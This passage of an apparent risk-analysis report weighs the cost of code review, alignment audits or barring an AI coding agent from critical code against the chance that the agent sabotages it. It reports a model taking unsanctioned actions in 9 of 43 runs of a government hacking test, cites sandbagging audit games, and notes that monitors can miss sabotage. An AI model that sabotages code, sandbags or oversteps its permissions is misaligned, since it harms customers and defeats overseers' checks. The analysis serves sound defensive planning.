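The $50 million figure for irreversible harm is harder to check. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that spread from one organisation to others, and found a median cost of $90 million. A flaw hidden in software that many customers run could spread in the same way. But the study deliberately selected extreme cases, so $50 million is plausible for a bad outcome and probably too high for an average one. The decision doesn't depend much on this figure, because at one failure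 in 100 years, the review pays for itself as long as the irreversible harm is above $5 million.

The choice depends on whose losses the firm counts. If the firm would go bankrupt after losing $20 million, its owners can ignore any losses beyond that, which its customers would bear. The owners would put the expected loss at $200,000 and the saving from the review at $120,000, so they would refuse to pay $150,000 for the review.

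The review budget looks adequate only if few changes are critical. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which a team of AI agents examines each proposed change, at an average cost of $15 to $25. For $150,000, the firm could buy 6,000 to 10,000 reviews a year, enough for 8% to 14% of the agent's 73,000 changes. The firm can restrict the service to chosen changes, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. Human reviewers, at $150 an hour and half an hour per change, could review only 2,000 changes a year for the same money, or five or six a day.

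No published figure supports the assumption that the review prevents 60% of the expected loss, but it needs to prevent only 21% to cover its cost. Anthropic's agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Those results are for ordinary bugs and don't measure how many flaws the agents missed. The firm could estimate the review's catch rate by planting flaws and counting how many it finds.

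The audit's price is an assumption too. The $400,000 would pay for about 11 audits as large as the British sandbagging game, and the firm might need several a year to keep up with model updates. The 30% saving lies between the 22% and 58% success rates in the AuditBench experiments. Even at 58%, the audit would save $162,000, less than half its price. But if five similar customers of the AI company shared one audit programme, each would pay $80,000 and save $84,000.

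### What if the sabotage rate is wrong?

The guess of one failure in 100 years has the least evidence behind it, so the table shows results for a lower and a higher rate, again in thousands of dollars a year.

| Failures a year | Expected loss | Review saves (cost 150) | Audit then saves (cost 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 420 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 420 |

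At 0.001, the review isn't worth its cost, and the firm should keep the $150,000 because nothing else on its list is worth buying. At 0.05, the audit is barely worth its cost, but the firm would need a larger budget to buy it, because the review and the audit together cost $550,000 and every other option in the plan prevents more harm per dollar than the audit does.

Evidence from real models varies widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test of hacking ability. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents. Neither count measures how often an agent sabotages a customer's code, and they differ largely because the models were working under different conditions.

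Developers' own risk ratings are no easier to use, because a rating like "low" can't be entered into the loss formula. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

Waiting for failures would take far too long. The review pays for itself if the rate of sabotage is above 0.0036 a year, and the firm would need 840 years without sabotage to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. A large developer can gather experience faster. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in five months, and no real conversation set off the most serious alert, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. If 20 million comparable runs contained no sabotage, the rate at the firm's workload would be below about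 0.011 a year, but that limit is too high to distinguish a rate of 0.01 from 0.001. A monitor can also miss sabotage, so the true limit would be higher.

### What would a better estimate be worth?

Suppose the firm gives a 40% probability to a rate of 0.001, 51% to 0.01 and 9% to 0.05. These average 0.01, so it plans to buy the review. If someone could tell it the true rate, its spending would change in two cases. At 0.001, it would cancel the review and be $108,000 better off. At 0.05, it would find extra money for the audit and gain $20,000. The expected benefit is

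0.40 × $108,000 + 0.09 × $20,000 = $45,000 a year.

The firm should therefore pay no more than $45,000 a year for a perfect answer, and less for the imperfect one that any real study would give. The figure is small because the review alone is the right choice at every rate between 0.0036 and 0.048, a thirteenfold range, and learning the exact rate within that range would not change the choice. The firm has already spent its budget, so it would also have to take the money for a study from something else.

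If 1,000 of the AI company's customers face this choice, the same answer could save them up to $45 million a year in total. The company is also better placed to look for that answer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new tests that the developer built from failures its staff saw during internal use. Such tests can't establish the yearly rate of sabotage at one customer, but they might rule out the higher guesses.

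### How would a fixed limit change the choice?

So far the firm has treated a 1% chance of losing $50 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $500,000. Supporters of fixed limits reject this equivalence for the most serious harms, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. Suppose the firm accepts at most a 0.3% chance per year of a failure that does more than $10 million of irreversible harm.

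Only sabotage is severe enough to count. If the review prevents 60% of it, the chance falls from 10 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, still above the limit. Adding the audit lowers it to 2.8. To meet the limit with evidence, the firm must buy both, which brings the total cost to $900,000 including its other three purchases.

The firm could instead bar the agent from critical code and have engineers write that code by hand. Suppose this costs $600,000 a year in extra work and removes the whole risk of sabotage. In thousands of dollars a year, the choices compare as follows:

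| Choice | Cost | Saving | Net gain | Chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 150 | 420 | 270 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Review and audit | 550 | 504 | −46 | 2.8 in 1,000 |
| Bar the agent from critical code | 600 | 700 | 100 | 0 |

The firm buys the review if there is no limit, but with the limit it bars the agent, giving up $170,000 a year of net gain in exchange for protection against a disaster. It doesn't choose the audit in either case. The audit could be the right choice only if the limit were between 2.8 and 4 in 1,000, because the review is enough under a looser limit and only the restriction meets a stricter one.

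The firm still has to guess the sabotage rate under the limit. At 0.001, the agent would meet the limit with no review, while at 0.05 the review and the audit together would still leave 14 chances in 1,000. The limit makes a correct guess more valuable, because a mistake can now lead the firm to do $600,000 of unnecessary work. If the firm can also bar the agent, knowing the true rate is worth about $129,000 a year without the limit and $212,000 with it.

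The firm also has to decide which harms the limit covers. If it lowered the threshold from $10 million to $1 million, customer data leaks would count. Even after the permissions check, the chance of a leak would be 20 in 1,000 a year, nearly seven times the limit, so the firm would have to keep the agent out of the customer database too.
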